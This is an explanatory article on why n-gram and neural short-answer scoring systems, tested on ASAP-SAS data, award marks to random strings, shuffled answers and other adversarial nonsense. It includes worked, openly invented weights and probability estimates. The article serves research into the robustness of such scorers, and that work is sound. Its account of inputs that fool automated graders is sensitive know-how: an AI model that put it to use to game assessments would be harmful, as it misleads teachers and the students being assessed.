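# Why n-gram classifiers accept random character strings as correct answers in automated essay and answer scoring

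## How does an n-gram scorer mark an answer, and why does it look at pieces of words?

In automated scoring, software marks students' written answers. Schools, testing organisations and online courses use it to save teachers work and to return marks quickly. Research on it began in the 1960s with Ellis Page's programs for grading essays. In *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014) recall his early finding that an essay's length correlates strongly with the mark a human gives it. Many later programs judge a text by the words and letter sequences it contains. One such program accepted a meaningless string of letters as a fully correct science answer, and Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) quote the string in the title of their paper, *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*.

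Automated scoring has two branches. Essay scoring marks longer texts for writing quality, sometimes together with content. Content scoring, often called automatic short answer grading, marks answers ranging from a phrase to a few sentences only on whether the content is right. Spelling and grammar don't count as long as a reader can tell what the student meant. Ding and colleagues give the example of a question about pandas' favourite food, where "Pandas eat bamboo", "Pandas feed on bamboo", "bamboo" and even "Pendas are eating bambboo" are all correct. A program that accepted only exact matches to one correct sentence would fail most of the students who knew the answer.

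An n-gram scorer has to generalise from answers that people have already marked. Horbach and Zesch (2019), in *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*, distinguish this approach from methods that measure how closely an answer resembles a model answer. Teachers mark several hundred or more answers to one question, and a training program searches them for properties that go with high or low marks. In Horbach and Zesch's example, a question about voltage, the phrase "electrical states" tends to appear in correct answers and the word "battery" in wrong ones. The pattern could well be reversed for a question about the power source in an experiment, so developers usually train a separate scorer for each question.

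In its plain form, the training program receives only student answers and their marks, with no textbook or statement of the right answer. It produces a statistical summary of which pieces of text went with which marks in that one set of answers.

The scorer needs a fairly large set of marked answers to train on. Zesch, Heilman and Cahill (2015), in *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring*, found that training on about 100 answers instead of about 1,000 lowered agreement with human markers by more than ten percentage points. They also point out that few teachers could mark 1,000 answers to a single question.

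### From text to features

An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent words or characters. "Eat bamboo" is a word bigram, and "ba" is a character bigram. Each n-gram can serve as a feature, a measurable property of an answer. In the simplest case, the feature records whether the answer contains that n-gram, such as "ba".

The table counts the character n-grams of two to five characters in the word "bamboo". The right-hand column shows which of them remain when a student writes "bambboo".

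| Length | N-grams in "bamboo" | Still present in "bambboo" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ba, am, mb, bo, oo | ba, am, mb, bo, oo |
| 3 | bam, amb, mbo, boo | bam, amb, boo |
| 4 | bamb, ambo, mboo | bamb |
| 5 | bambo, amboo | none |

The correct spelling, "bamboo", yields 14 fragments, plus the whole word as a fifteenth feature. The misspelling "bambboo" keeps nine of the 14 fragments but loses the whole word. A scorer that uses only whole words treats "bambboo" as unrelated to "bamboo", and ignores it unless enough students made the same mistake in the training answers.

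A set of student answers contains a huge number of different n-grams, so developers keep only the common ones. Ding and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent character n-grams of two to five characters, the 10,000 most frequent word n-grams of one to five words, and the length of the answer. Each answer becomes a row of about 20,000 values, nearly all of them zero. The row records that "bam" and "boo" occur somewhere in the answer, but not where they occur or whether they came from the same word.

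The training program gives every feature a weight, which is positive if the feature pushes towards a higher mark and negative if it pushes towards a lower one. In much of this literature, the program is a linear support vector machine. It treats each marked answer as a point in a space with one axis per feature, then finds the flat boundary that separates answers with one mark from answers with another and leaves the widest gap to the nearest answers. Real answers never separate perfectly, so it allows some on the wrong side at a penalty. The slope of the boundary along an axis gives the weight of that feature. A new answer becomes a point in the same space, and the side it falls on decides the mark. Where a question allows three or four different marks, the software fits several boundaries and combines their results.

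Other linear methods work similarly. Heilman and Madnani (2013) used logistic regression, which also gives each feature a weight, in their scoring competition entry, published as *ETS*. All of these methods split the credit for a word among overlapping fragments such as "bam" and "amb".

### Why fragments at all?

Scorers usually look at pieces of words to account for spelling errors. Zesch and colleagues use character n-grams of three to five characters mainly for this reason, since a partly correct word can still influence the mark. Higgins and colleagues give the same reason. Heilman and Madnani used character n-grams of five to eight characters without giving a reason, though Ding and colleagues later cited their system as an example of the practice.

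Shorter fragments make a scorer more tolerant of typing errors. All five bigrams of "bamboo" survive the extra "b", but neither of its five-character fragments does, so a scorer that used only fragments of five or more characters would find no match in the misspelled word. But short fragments are less specific, because "oo" also occurs in "food" and "look".

### The test data

Most experiments on this subject use ASAP-SAS, the public collection of short answers from the Automated Student Assessment Prize. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the competition, which ran on the data science platform Kaggle in 2012 with 256 teams and $100,000 in prizes. US state education departments supplied the answers. The students were in Grade 10, except those who answered question 10, who were in Grade 8. The table follows Higgins and colleagues. Its last column gives the agreement between two human markers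 as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), where 1 is perfect.

| Question | Subject | Training answers | Average words | Marks | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | 1,672 | 47 | 0–3 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Science | 1,278 | 59 | 0–3 | 0.92 |
| 3 | English | 1,808 | 48 | 0–2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | English | 1,657 | 40 | 0–2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | Biology | 1,795 | 25 | 0–3 | 0.95 |
| 6 | Biology | 1,797 | 23 | 0–3 | 0.96 |
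| 7 | English | 1,799 | 41 | 0–2 | 0.97 |
| 8 | English | 1,799 | 53 | 0–2 | 0.86 |
| 9 | English | 1,798 | 50 | 0–2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | Science | 1,640 | 41 | 0–2 | 0.88 |

The data have some flaws. Students typed some answers and handwrote others, which were transcribed later. In question 10, a processing fault inserted spaces throughout the text, often in the middle of words. This damages word features more than short character fragments.

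The competition improved the reputation of simple features. All five prize-winning systems relied on the words, word stems or character sequences in an answer, and only the winner, Luis Tandalla, also wrote rules by hand for particular questions. He beat the runner-up narrowly, by 0.747 to 0.739. Higgins and colleagues concluded that word choice alone predicts human marks well on these questions. They also warned that a scorer built on surface features will fail on answers where those features no longer correlate with knowledge of the subject, and that people looking for easy marks will write such answers.

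### Measuring agreement

Horbach and Zesch credit the ASAP competition with making QWK the near-standard measure in content scoring. It compares two sets of marks for the same answers, and *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) gives the general definition, which for squared penalties comes to:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{h,m} (h-m)^2 \, N(h,m)$$

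Here $D$ is the weighted disagreement, and $N(h,m)$ is the number of answers to which the human gave mark $h$ and the machine gave mark $m$. $D_{\text{observed}}$ uses the actual counts. $D_{\text{chance}}$ uses the counts expected if the machine gave marks in the same proportions but without regard to the answers. Because the difference between the marks is squared, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

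Suppose a teacher marks ten answers on a scale of 0 to 2 and gives four 0s, two 1s and four 2s. Scorer A agrees on eight of them but gives a 1 to one of the 0s and a 1 to one of the 2s. Its weighted disagreement is 1 + 1 = 2, the disagreement expected by chance is 14, and its QWK is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Scorer B also agrees on eight, so both scorers are 80% accurate, but it gives a 2 to one of the 0s and a 0 to one of the 2s. Its weighted disagreement is 4 + 4 = 8, the disagreement expected by chance is 16, and its QWK is 0.50. A scorer that gave every answer a 1 would have a QWK of 0.

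### Do the fragments work?

Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, tested the spelling argument on ASAP-SAS. In the first 20 answers to each question, just under 10,000 words and punctuation marks in all, they found 297 spelling errors, or about 3%. Some errors were so common that a scorer could learn them as words. For example, the answers to question 2 contain "streched" 117 times and "strech" 31 times. An answer's error rate showed no significant correlation with its mark, so the human markers seem to have ignored spelling, as they should.

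The researchers then trained two support vector machines for each of the ten questions, one on word n-grams only and one that also used character n-grams of two to four characters. Averaged over the questions, the word-only scorers reached a QWK of 0.66, and adding character n-grams raised this to 0.68. Correcting the spelling of the test answers, by software or by hand, changed neither figure. At the rate real students misspell words, then, misspellings hardly affected the scorers' performance, so the character n-grams had little to correct for.

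The case for using pieces of words is stronger when spelling is worse. Horbach and colleagues added artificial errors to up to half of all words, either by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters in randomly chosen words or by using misspellings that students had really made. Random errors hurt the scorers more than realistic misspellings, and errors confined to content words, such as nouns and verbs, hurt more than errors spread over all words. Across these conditions, they describe the scorers with character n-grams as "largely robust" and the word-only scorers as not.

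Ding and colleagues later wrote that up to 50% spelling errors do not significantly influence performance. That summary is more favorable than the original, which also reports a substantial drop as errors accumulate, especially without character n-grams and when the errors follow no pattern. Horbach and Zesch were more cautious in their later account of the same experiment. The safer reading is that heavy misspelling lowers agreement with human markers, and that character n-grams reduce the drop considerably.

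It is doubtful that the same holds for neural networks, which learn their own representation of a text. In *How to account for mispellings*, Riordan, Flor and Pugh (2019) added character input to a network's word input, which raised its mean QWK on ASAP-SAS from 0.756 to 0.760. Correcting the spelling in the answers instead raised it to 0.766. The benefit of character input also did not grow with the number of misspellings in an answer, as it should have if the network were using characters to recognize misspelled words.

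### Measuring rejection

All these figures come from answers that students wrote in earnest, and a high QWK on such answers does not guarantee that a scorer will mark other input correctly. Ding and colleagues therefore also report the adversarial rejection rate (ARR), the percentage of adversarial answers that get zero points. An adversarial answer is a wrong or meaningless answer that researchers make to test a scorer. If a scorer gives zero to 900 of 1,000 nonsense answers, its ARR is 90%. The other 100 count as accepted, however many points they got.

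The ARR is of little use by itself, because a program that failed every student would reach 100% but have a QWK of zero on real answers. Judging a scorer requires both numbers, and Ding and colleagues focus on the trade-off between them.

### Where n-gram scorers stand today

Research has largely moved on from n-gram scorers. According to *Alice* (2026), a paper on a German scoring benchmark, the change came with BERT, a transformer neural network trained on large amounts of general text before being adapted to particular tasks. More recently, a growing number of researchers have simply given a large language model instructions for marking. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) is typical of current work in comparing BERT-based classifiers with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on biology answers. Researchers still use the 2012 competition data, although newer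 methods have largely replaced the ones that won. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools 890 results from language models on the same ten questions.

Researchers now use simple text features mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), for instance, compares three language models with scorers that use only answer length, shared keywords and similar word statistics. These simpler scorers resemble the n-gram scorer but don't use its thousands of text fragments.

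The scoring methods used in commercial products are harder to determine. Horbach and Zesch wrote in 2019 that commercial systems used n-gram-type scorers. In *EXPATS*, a 2021 paper on a scoring toolkit, Manabe and Hagiwara found that hand-designed features were still widely used because people can interpret the resulting models. Both statements are at least five years old, and such scorers may well make up a smaller share of those in use in 2026.

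## What happened when researchers submitted random strings?

In 2020, when n-gram scorers were still a standard choice for content scoring, Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether students could cheat them with answers that no teacher would accept. A student who has no idea what pandas eat might write "banana bamboo carrots grass" and hope that one of the words earns a point. Higgins and Heilman had already shown in 2014 that some tricks could work on scorers from the ASAP competition, such as repeating an answer several times or padding it with academic words and words from the question. Ding and colleagues asked whether cheating could work even without such tricks.

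The researchers needed a large amount of text that was definitely wrong. Most research on fooling machine learning systems instead changes a genuine input so little that its meaning stays the same, as when a few small patches on a stop sign make an image classifier mislabel it. That method wouldn't work here, because a correct answer changed in this way would still be correct.

### The two scorers

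The researchers chose two scorers they considered typical of practice at the time and avoided highly tuned systems, whose weaknesses might not be shared by others. They trained both only on the original ASAP-SAS training answers, so the training data included no deliberate nonsense.

One system was a support vector machine that used the 20,000 n-gram features and the answer length described above. It reached a QWK of 0.673 on real student answers. The winner of the 2012 competition had done clearly better, though Ding and colleagues call both of their systems state of the art.

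The other was a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Riordan and colleagues had designed it for their study of misspellings. It works in five steps:

1. The network looks up each word in a table that gives 100 numbers for every known word. These numbers come from earlier training on general text, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. All unknown words share a single entry.
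2. A separate component scans the letters of each word in windows of three, four and five characters and adds its own numbers to those from the table.
3. The recurrent part runs through the answer forwards and backwards, and produces a long row of values at each word.
4. For each position in that row, the network keeps only the largest value that occurred anywhere in the answer. Engineers call this max pooling.
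5. A last layer turns the surviving values into one number between 0 and 1, which the software converts to the question's marking scale.

Unlike the n-gram scorer, this network has some access to word order, because the running summary at each word depends on the words around it. Its QWK was 0.7705, the same figure Riordan and colleagues had reported for their best model, which worked on answers with corrected spelling. Ding and colleagues don't say whether they also corrected the spelling of the nonsense. This could matter because a spelling corrector might turn some of it into real words.

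### Making 25,000 wrong answers

The researchers generated 1,000 answers with each of 25 methods, which the table groups into nine kinds. The examples that draw on student answers use answers to question 3, which asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons.

| Kind of answer | Method | Sets of 1,000 | Start of an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Draw letters and spaces, all equally likely | 1 | fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter |
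| Character n-grams from general text | Draw pieces of one to five characters, common pieces more often | 5 | dunlssed ayed an oumr kehese ows |
| Character n-grams from student answers | The same | 5 | nothke fthon thechaney adas eatats difear gereleav |
| Random words | Draw words from a general vocabulary, all equally likely | 1 | footage flubbed birthplace parry's cicadas |
| Word n-grams from general text | Draw runs of one to five words, common runs more often | 5 | vigor in the late nineteenth older the nature |
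| Word n-grams from student answers | The same | 5 | environment however pythons in australia because support their |
| Noun list | Draw nouns from the question's reading material and student answers | 1 | panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python America |
| Shuffled answer | Take a correct answer and put its words in random order | 1 | bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need eat |
| GPT-2 text | Let a language model continue the opening words of a student answer | 1 | which is the same as eating a human |

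The general text came from the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English from many kinds of sources. "Panda" and "koala" are rare there but common in student answers to question 3, where a word like "cat" is unlikely. With both collections, the researchers could see how much the question's vocabulary helped a wrong answer.

If every word in the vocabulary is equally likely to be drawn, most of the random words are rare ones such as "flubbed". Drawing single words by frequency instead produces text full of "the", "of" and "in".

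Purely random characters served as a baseline. Ding and colleagues didn't expect students to type them, and called the crudest kinds of nonsense a "worst case scenario" that any sound scorer should reject. Other kinds simulate plausible cheating. The noun list simulates an answer from a student who has noticed that nouns seem to earn marks. Text from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, simulates an answer from a student who searches the internet for words from the question and copies whatever comes up.

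The researchers also had to avoid generating correct answers by accident. In a pilot experiment, they trained ordinary n-gram language models on the student answers. These models choose each word based on the words before it, and many of the resulting answers had correct content. For the real experiment, they therefore drew each piece independently of the one before it and did not train GPT-2 on student answers.

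These precautions work better for some kinds of text than for others. The researchers treat all 25,000 texts as worth zero points and report no human marks for them. Nobody would give a point to random letters, but one of the GPT-2 examples mentions that the panda has to eat bamboo, which is true and relevant to the question. Shuffled answers are also debatable. A lenient teacher could well accept "bamboo Pandas eat like to" because its meaning is clear, though Ding and colleagues hold that a scorer should reject it. It is much harder to tell which animal eats what in a shuffled answer of 50 words.

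### How much did the scorers accept?

Averaged over all kinds of adversarial answer, the n-gram scorer rejected about 77% and the network 53%. The network therefore accepted about twice as many, and it did worse on each kind. But it agreed much better with human markers on real answers, so a developer who compared the two by QWK alone would have chosen the network.

Neither average estimates how often a cheating student would succeed. Both depend on the mix of methods, and 11 of the 25 sets consist of letter jumbles that students would be unlikely to submit. In both averages, an answer that earned one point out of three also counts the same as one that earned full marks.

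The n-gram scorer accepted shuffled correct answers more often than any other adversarial input. Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that a scorer accepted up to 60% of them. This is close to what one should expect from an n-gram scorer, because shuffling preserves every word, the character n-grams inside words, and the length of the answer. It destroys only the runs of two to five words and the character n-grams that cross a space. A scorer that used only single words would have had to give a shuffled answer the same mark as the original, because the two would have had exactly the same features.

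Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2021) summarize the experiment in a set of German workshop slides, *Innovative Tools in der Hochschulbildung*, writing that the system accepts up to 60% of the adversarial answers. This figure is most likely an average over the ten questions rather than the worst result, because the scorers did much worse on some individual questions.

### Why familiar pieces worked better

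Both scorers accepted more nonsense drawn from student answers than from the Brown Corpus. With character n-grams from student answers, they also accepted more as the pieces got longer. Ding and colleagues suggest that longer pieces contain more real words, which the scorers may treat as signs of a correct answer. Their examples for question 3 fit this explanation. The jumble of single characters has little a reader would connect with the question except a chance "eat". The four-character version has "eat", "thon" and "leav", and the five-character version has "bear", "same" and "koal".

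For the n-gram scorer, a small calculation makes the effect clearer. A string of 20 characters contains 70 character n-grams of two to five characters (19 + 18 + 17 + 16), and these are the lengths that the scorer looks up. Suppose someone assembles the string from pieces of student answers:

| Length of pieces | Number of pieces | N-grams certain to come from student answers | Share of all 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
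| 1 character | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 characters | 10 | 10 | 14% |
| 5 characters | 4 | 40 | 57% |

A five-character piece contains ten n-grams that are certain to appear in the student answers: four bigrams, three trigrams, two four-character n-grams and the piece itself. A two-character piece contains only itself. N-grams that span two or more pieces match the student answers only by chance. Because the researchers drew common pieces more often, many of the certain matches will be in the scorer's vocabulary of 10,000 n-grams.

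This arithmetic doesn't apply to the network, which has no list of n-grams, but longer pieces probably helped there too. All made-up words share one entry for unknown words, so the network can distinguish them only by their letters. When the pieces are long enough to form "eat" or "bear", the network uses those words' own entries, with the associations learned in training. Max pooling may add to the problem, because it preserves a strong value from one familiar word however much gibberish surrounds it. This explanation is conjecture, since Ding and colleagues did not examine the inside of the network.

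### Two questions on which almost any string passed

The n-gram scorer for question 2 accepted more than 90% of the purely random character strings, and so did the network on question 10. Familiar vocabulary cannot explain these results, because the strings were not based on student answers or on English.

Such figures also show that a school using a scorer for one of the ten questions learns little from the scorer's average over all ten. A scorer that rejected every random string on nine questions but accepted 90% of them on the tenth would still have an average rejection rate of 91%.

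Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, describe Question 2 as a task on the stretchability of polymers. It appears to be the "Polymer Investigation" from Connecticut's state science test, which *CAPT Science 2011 Administration* (2011) prints in full. In the experiment, a student hangs weights from samples of four plastics for five minutes, records how far each one stretched in millimetres, and then does a second trial. Students answering the question must draw a conclusion from the data and suggest two ways to improve the experiment.

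Under Connecticut's marking guide, a valid conclusion with two improvements earns three points. Acceptable improvements include running more trials, using samples of the same thickness and stating how much weight hung from each clamp. One valid improvement without a valid conclusion earns one point, and an answer with "little or no correct information" earns zero. A human marker following these rules would have to give a random string zero.

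Ding and colleagues don't explain why the network failed on question 10. Stray spaces in the student answers to that question may have contributed, because they split words into non-words, and the network learned from good answers full of them. The researchers didn't test this, and the n-gram scorer for question 10 was not the worst of the n-gram scorers, even though its answers had the same stray spaces.

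Laarmann-Quante and colleagues trained a scorer with the same kinds of features on the original answers to question 2, and it rejected nearly all of the character-level nonsense they submitted. The question alone therefore does not determine the result for question 2 either.

### Why "nswvtnvakgxpm"?

To find out what had gone wrong on question 2, Ding and colleagues looked at the features of the strings that the n-gram scorer had given the highest mark. The top three features were the character bigrams "ns", "nv" and "kg". All three appear in "nswvtnvakgxpm", the highest-scoring string quoted in the paper's title.

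The researchers write that these bigrams are "likely" to come from words that appear in correct answers. They suggest "constant" for "ns" and "investigation" for "nv", and they regard "kg" as itself an important word. The printed question from Connecticut supports "kg" and "constant" better than "investigation". It mentions weights but not kilograms, so students who wrote "kg" may have been proposing a definite weight, which is one of the improvements that earn a point. "Constant" would suit an answer about keeping the weight or the length of the samples the same. "Investigation" appears in the question, so students with poor answers could copy it just as easily.

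Inspecting the features can't establish that the three bigrams caused the high marks. A direct test would change "kg" to another pair of letters in an accepted string and mark it again, or retrain the scorer without those three features. Ding and colleagues report neither test. They did retrain the scorer without any character n-grams, and it then rejected most of the nonsense, but they removed single-word features at the same time.

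There is still some reason to think the bigrams mattered. "Top" seems to mean most frequent here, since the researchers later call them frequent bigrams. In uniformly random text, every pair of letters should appear equally often, so if three pairs are unusually common in the highest-scoring strings, they probably helped those strings score well.

But they cannot account for most of the acceptances. With 26 letters and a space there are 27 × 27 = 729 possible pairs of characters. The chance that a random string of length $L$ contains at least one of the three bigrams is roughly:

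$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{729}\right)^{L-1}$$

The right value for $L$ is uncertain. Ding and colleagues say they drew characters until a string was as long as the average student answer, which would be about 48 words, or some 250 characters. Yet "nswvtnvakgxpm" has only 13 characters, and their other example has 33. They may have printed only part of each string or measured length in some other way. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues, who followed them in making noun lists, give a length of 44 characters.

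| Length of string | Chance of containing "ns", "nv" or "kg" |
|---|---|
| 13 characters | 5% |
| 44 characters | 16% |
| 250 characters | 64% |

All three values are well below 90%, the share of random strings that the scorer accepted. Even at the greatest length, about a third of the strings would contain none of the three bigrams, and at the lengths of the printed examples, the great majority would contain none. "Ns", "nv" and "kg" may explain why some strings got three points instead of one or two, but the scorer must have given points to many other strings that contained none of them.

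## How does a meaningless string add up to a high mark?

The strings without "ns", "nv" or "kg" must have earned points from something else in the scorer's calculation, which is mostly addition and simple enough to follow by hand.

### The sum behind the mark

To choose between two marks, a linear scorer computes one number for the answer:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Here $x$ is the row of feature values for the answer and $n$ is the number of features, about 20,000 in the scorer of Ding and colleagues. The value $x_i$ is 1 if the answer contains n-gram number $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight learned for that n-gram in training. The intercept $b$ is a constant that the scorer adds whatever the answer contains. If the sum is above zero, the scorer gives the higher of the two marks, and otherwise the lower.

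An n-gram outside the scorer's vocabulary has no $x_i$, so it doesn't change the sum. The scorer therefore doesn't penalize a string for containing mostly unfamiliar n-grams. A blank answer contains no n-grams, so its sum is just the intercept plus whatever the length feature adds.

Not every support vector machine adds up features in this way. These programs compare answers by means of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are, and some kernels produce curved boundaries. Ding and colleagues used the support vector machine from Weka, a free machine learning package, inside a scoring toolkit called ESCRITO, and kept Weka's default kernel. Weka's *Class PolyKernel*, the documentation page for that kernel, gives its formula:

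$$K(x, y) = \langle x, y \rangle^p$$

The angle brackets mean the program multiplies the two answers' values for each feature and adds up the products. If every value is 0 or 1, the result is the number of features the two answers share. The default exponent $p$ is 1, which makes the kernel linear and the boundary flat.

With an exponent of 2, the calculation would include the product of every pair of features. The scorer could then have learned to credit "kg" only in answers that also contained "weight". A linear scorer can't do this unless the two words are close enough together to form a word n-gram. The bigram "kg" adds the same amount to the sum in a sensible sentence as in gibberish.

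By default, Weka also normalizes every feature before training so that it runs from 0 to 1 over the training answers, according to *Class SMO*, the documentation for Weka's support vector machine. This doesn't change n-gram features that are already 0 or 1, but it stops answer length from adding more than its weight for any answer within the range seen in training. However, *Class SMO* recommends turning normalization off, for speed, when data are stored in a compact format that leaves out zeros, and n-gram data suit that format. Without normalization, length would enter the sum as a raw count and could outweigh dozens of n-grams. Ding and colleagues don't say which setting they used, or whether their n-gram features recorded presence or the number of occurrences. The example below assumes presence and normalized length.

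### The title string, worked through

The string "nswvtnvakgxpm" has 13 characters and therefore 12 bigrams: ns, sw, wv, vt, tn, nv, va, ak, kg, gx, xp and pm. It also has 11 trigrams, ten four-character n-grams and nine five-character n-grams, for a total of 42 n-grams.

Ding and colleagues didn't publish their scorer's weights, so the weights in this table are invented. They are used to choose between 0 and 3 points, and a positive weight favours 3.

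| Bigram | A word it could come from | Invented weight |
|---|---|---|
| ns | constant | +0.30 |
| sw | answer | −0.05 |
| nv | investigation | +0.20 |
| va | vary | +0.10 |
| ak | make | −0.05 |
| kg | kg | +0.45 |
| xp | experiment | +0.05 |
| pm | equipment | +0.05 |
| wv, vt, tn, gx | not in the vocabulary | none |
| Total | | +1.05 |

Suppose that none of the 30 longer n-grams is in the vocabulary, that the string is so short that its length adds nothing, and that the intercept is −0.70. The sum is then:

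$$s = -0.70 + 1.05 = 0.35$$

This sum is positive, so the scorer ranks 3 points above 0. Without "kg", the sum would be −0.10, and the scorer would rank 0 higher.

Suppose a student writes "The plastic stretched because it was weak", which doesn't answer the question. The same invented scorer might give +0.20 for "stretched" and +0.05 for "plastic", but −0.15 for "because", −0.20 for "it was", −0.40 for "weak" and −0.05 for the bigram "ak". These weights add up to −0.55, ignoring the sentence's many other n-grams. Adding the intercept brings the sum to −1.25, so the student gets 0.

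If the student typed the wrong sentence and then the title string, "ak" would still count only once, and the sum would be −0.15. Because of the added sentence, the student would lose the three points that the gibberish earned alone.

The wrong answers in the training data are in more or less ordinary English, so the words and phrases typical of them are among the features with negative weights. A random string contains almost none of these. It may contain a few bigrams with negative weights, such as "sw" in the table, but no word like "weak". It also lacks the phrases that earn real students points, so its sum usually stays fairly close to the intercept, and a difference of a few tenths can decide the mark.

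### From sums to marks

Question 2 has four possible marks, and a single sum can only choose between two. Weka therefore trains a separate classifier for every pair of marks, six in this case, each with its own weights and its own intercept. Each classifier casts one vote, and the mark with the most votes wins. For the title string, the six sums might look like this (again with invented numbers):

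| Comparison | Sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +0.25 | 1 |
| 0 or 2 | +0.30 | 2 |
| 0 or 3 | +0.35 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | +0.10 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | +0.20 | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | +0.05 | 3 |

A score of three points gets three votes, two points gets two, one point gets one, and zero gets none. So the scorer marks the string as fully correct, even though none of the six sums is large.

Only three of the six classifiers can vote for 0. The other three learned from answers that had all earned at least one point, so they vote for a passing mark whatever the input is. A string is therefore guaranteed a zero only if all three classifiers that can vote for 0 do so. If two do, another mark can still tie with 0 or beat it by three votes to two. If only one does, the other five votes fall on three marks, so at least one of those marks gets two or more votes and the string passes.

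### Why short fragments do most of the work

A given bigram has a 1 in 729 chance of appearing at any one position in a random string. The chance is 1 in 19,683 for a given trigram, 1 in 531,441 for a given four-character n-gram, and about 1 in 14 million for a given five-character n-gram.

The scorer's vocabulary probably contains more long n-grams than short ones because more long ones exist, but this doesn't make up for the difference. Ding and colleagues don't report how their 10,000 character n-grams divide by length, so the table is based on an assumed but plausible split. It gives the average number of different known n-grams in a random string.

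| Length of n-gram | Assumed number in vocabulary | Matches in 13 characters | Matches in 250 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 8 | 145 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 1.4 | 31 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

On these assumptions, more than 80% of the matches are bigrams at either length. A random string would match almost no features in a scorer like Heilman and Madnani's, which used only character n-grams of five to eight characters, so the scorer's intercepts would determine the mark.

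Whole words are just as rare. To count as a word, "kg" normally needs a space on either side, so four particular characters must appear in a row. A random string of 250 characters has a 29% chance of containing "kg" as a bigram but only about a 0.05% chance of containing it as a separate word. Spaces come up once in 27 draws on average, so the "words" in such a string average about 26 letters. The scorer's 10,000 word n-grams therefore have almost no effect on the marks it gives random strings.

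### Could fragments get 90% of strings accepted?

One can turn the earlier calculation round and ask how many bigrams like "ns", "nv" and "kg" it would take to get 90% of random strings accepted. If any one of $k$ bigrams were enough to get a string of length $L$ accepted, the acceptance rate would be about:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{729}\right)^{L-1}$$

| Length of string | Smallest $k$ for 90% acceptance |
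|---|---|
| 13 characters | 128 |
| 44 characters | 39 |
| 250 characters | 7 |

If the strings are 250 characters long, seven bigrams that can each earn a point alone would be enough to explain the high marks. If they are 13 characters long, more than one in six of all possible bigrams would need to be that powerful, which is hard to believe. Both numbers are minimums because the calculation ignores bigrams with negative weights.

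It seems more likely that many small weights added up. Suppose the scorer knows 500 bigrams, with weights that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the intercept is again −0.70. A random string of 250 characters contains about 145 of these bigrams. Their weights largely cancel out, so only about 8% of strings score above zero. If every weight were just 0.01 higher, the typical sum would rise by 1.45, and about 93% of strings would pass. No single bigram would be responsible, so looking at the top three features would not reveal the cause.

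*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the same effect in image recognition. The researchers changed every pixel of an image slightly, always in the direction that pushed the classifier towards a mistake. Each change shifted the sum very little, but the total shift grew with the number of pixels. On images of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. By contrast, nobody chooses the bigrams in a random string to suit the weights, so their contributions would add up in the string's favour only if the weights were positive on average.

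Longer answers contain more different bigrams, so if they also tend to get higher marks, training may give many ordinary bigrams a slightly positive weight. This is a guess without the scorer's actual weights.

The length feature is a less convincing explanation. Ding and colleagues call it only "answer length", which could mean words or characters. A random string of 250 characters has only about ten "words", compared with about 48 in an average student answer. If the feature measures words and longer answers tend to score higher, it would count against random strings. If it measures characters, it could help them, because a string as long as an average answer would get an average value.

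The simplest explanation would be a positive intercept. If the intercept in the worked example were +0.10 instead of −0.70, the title string would still have a sum of +0.20 without any contribution from "ns", "nv" and "kg", and even a blank answer would pass this comparison. A positive intercept would also apply to strings of any length, so the uncertainty about length would no longer matter. A researcher could easily test this by having Weka report the intercept of each pairwise classifier or by submitting a blank answer. Ding and colleagues report neither check.

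Their retraining experiment suggests that the character n-grams were probably necessary for the high acceptance rate on question 2. When retrained without character n-grams and single words, the scorer rejected 100% of most kinds of nonsense, and the exceptions they mention were made of word n-grams. Random character strings contain almost no words, so removing the single words hardly affects the result for them. But retraining also produces new intercepts, so the experiment can't rule out that the original intercepts were high enough for a few weakly positive bigrams to produce a high mark.

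### Why there is no region marked "unknown"

Each pairwise classifier assigns every possible input to one of two groups, even input unlike anything in training. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) analysed this problem for image recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. One of their examples is a support vector machine trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds. It may well classify a raccoon as a dog, because training fixed only the boundary between the known animals and did not limit how far the dog side extends.

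They call the space far from all known examples open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there. Their measure of the danger is open space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class, such as "dog", and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space that the classifier labels as that class, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and all the training examples of the class. The result is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any known example. With a flat boundary, the accepted side extends forever, so this share approaches 1 as the ball grows. Ordinary training counts only mistakes on the training examples, not this share. Scheirer and colleagues propose minimizing a combination of both.

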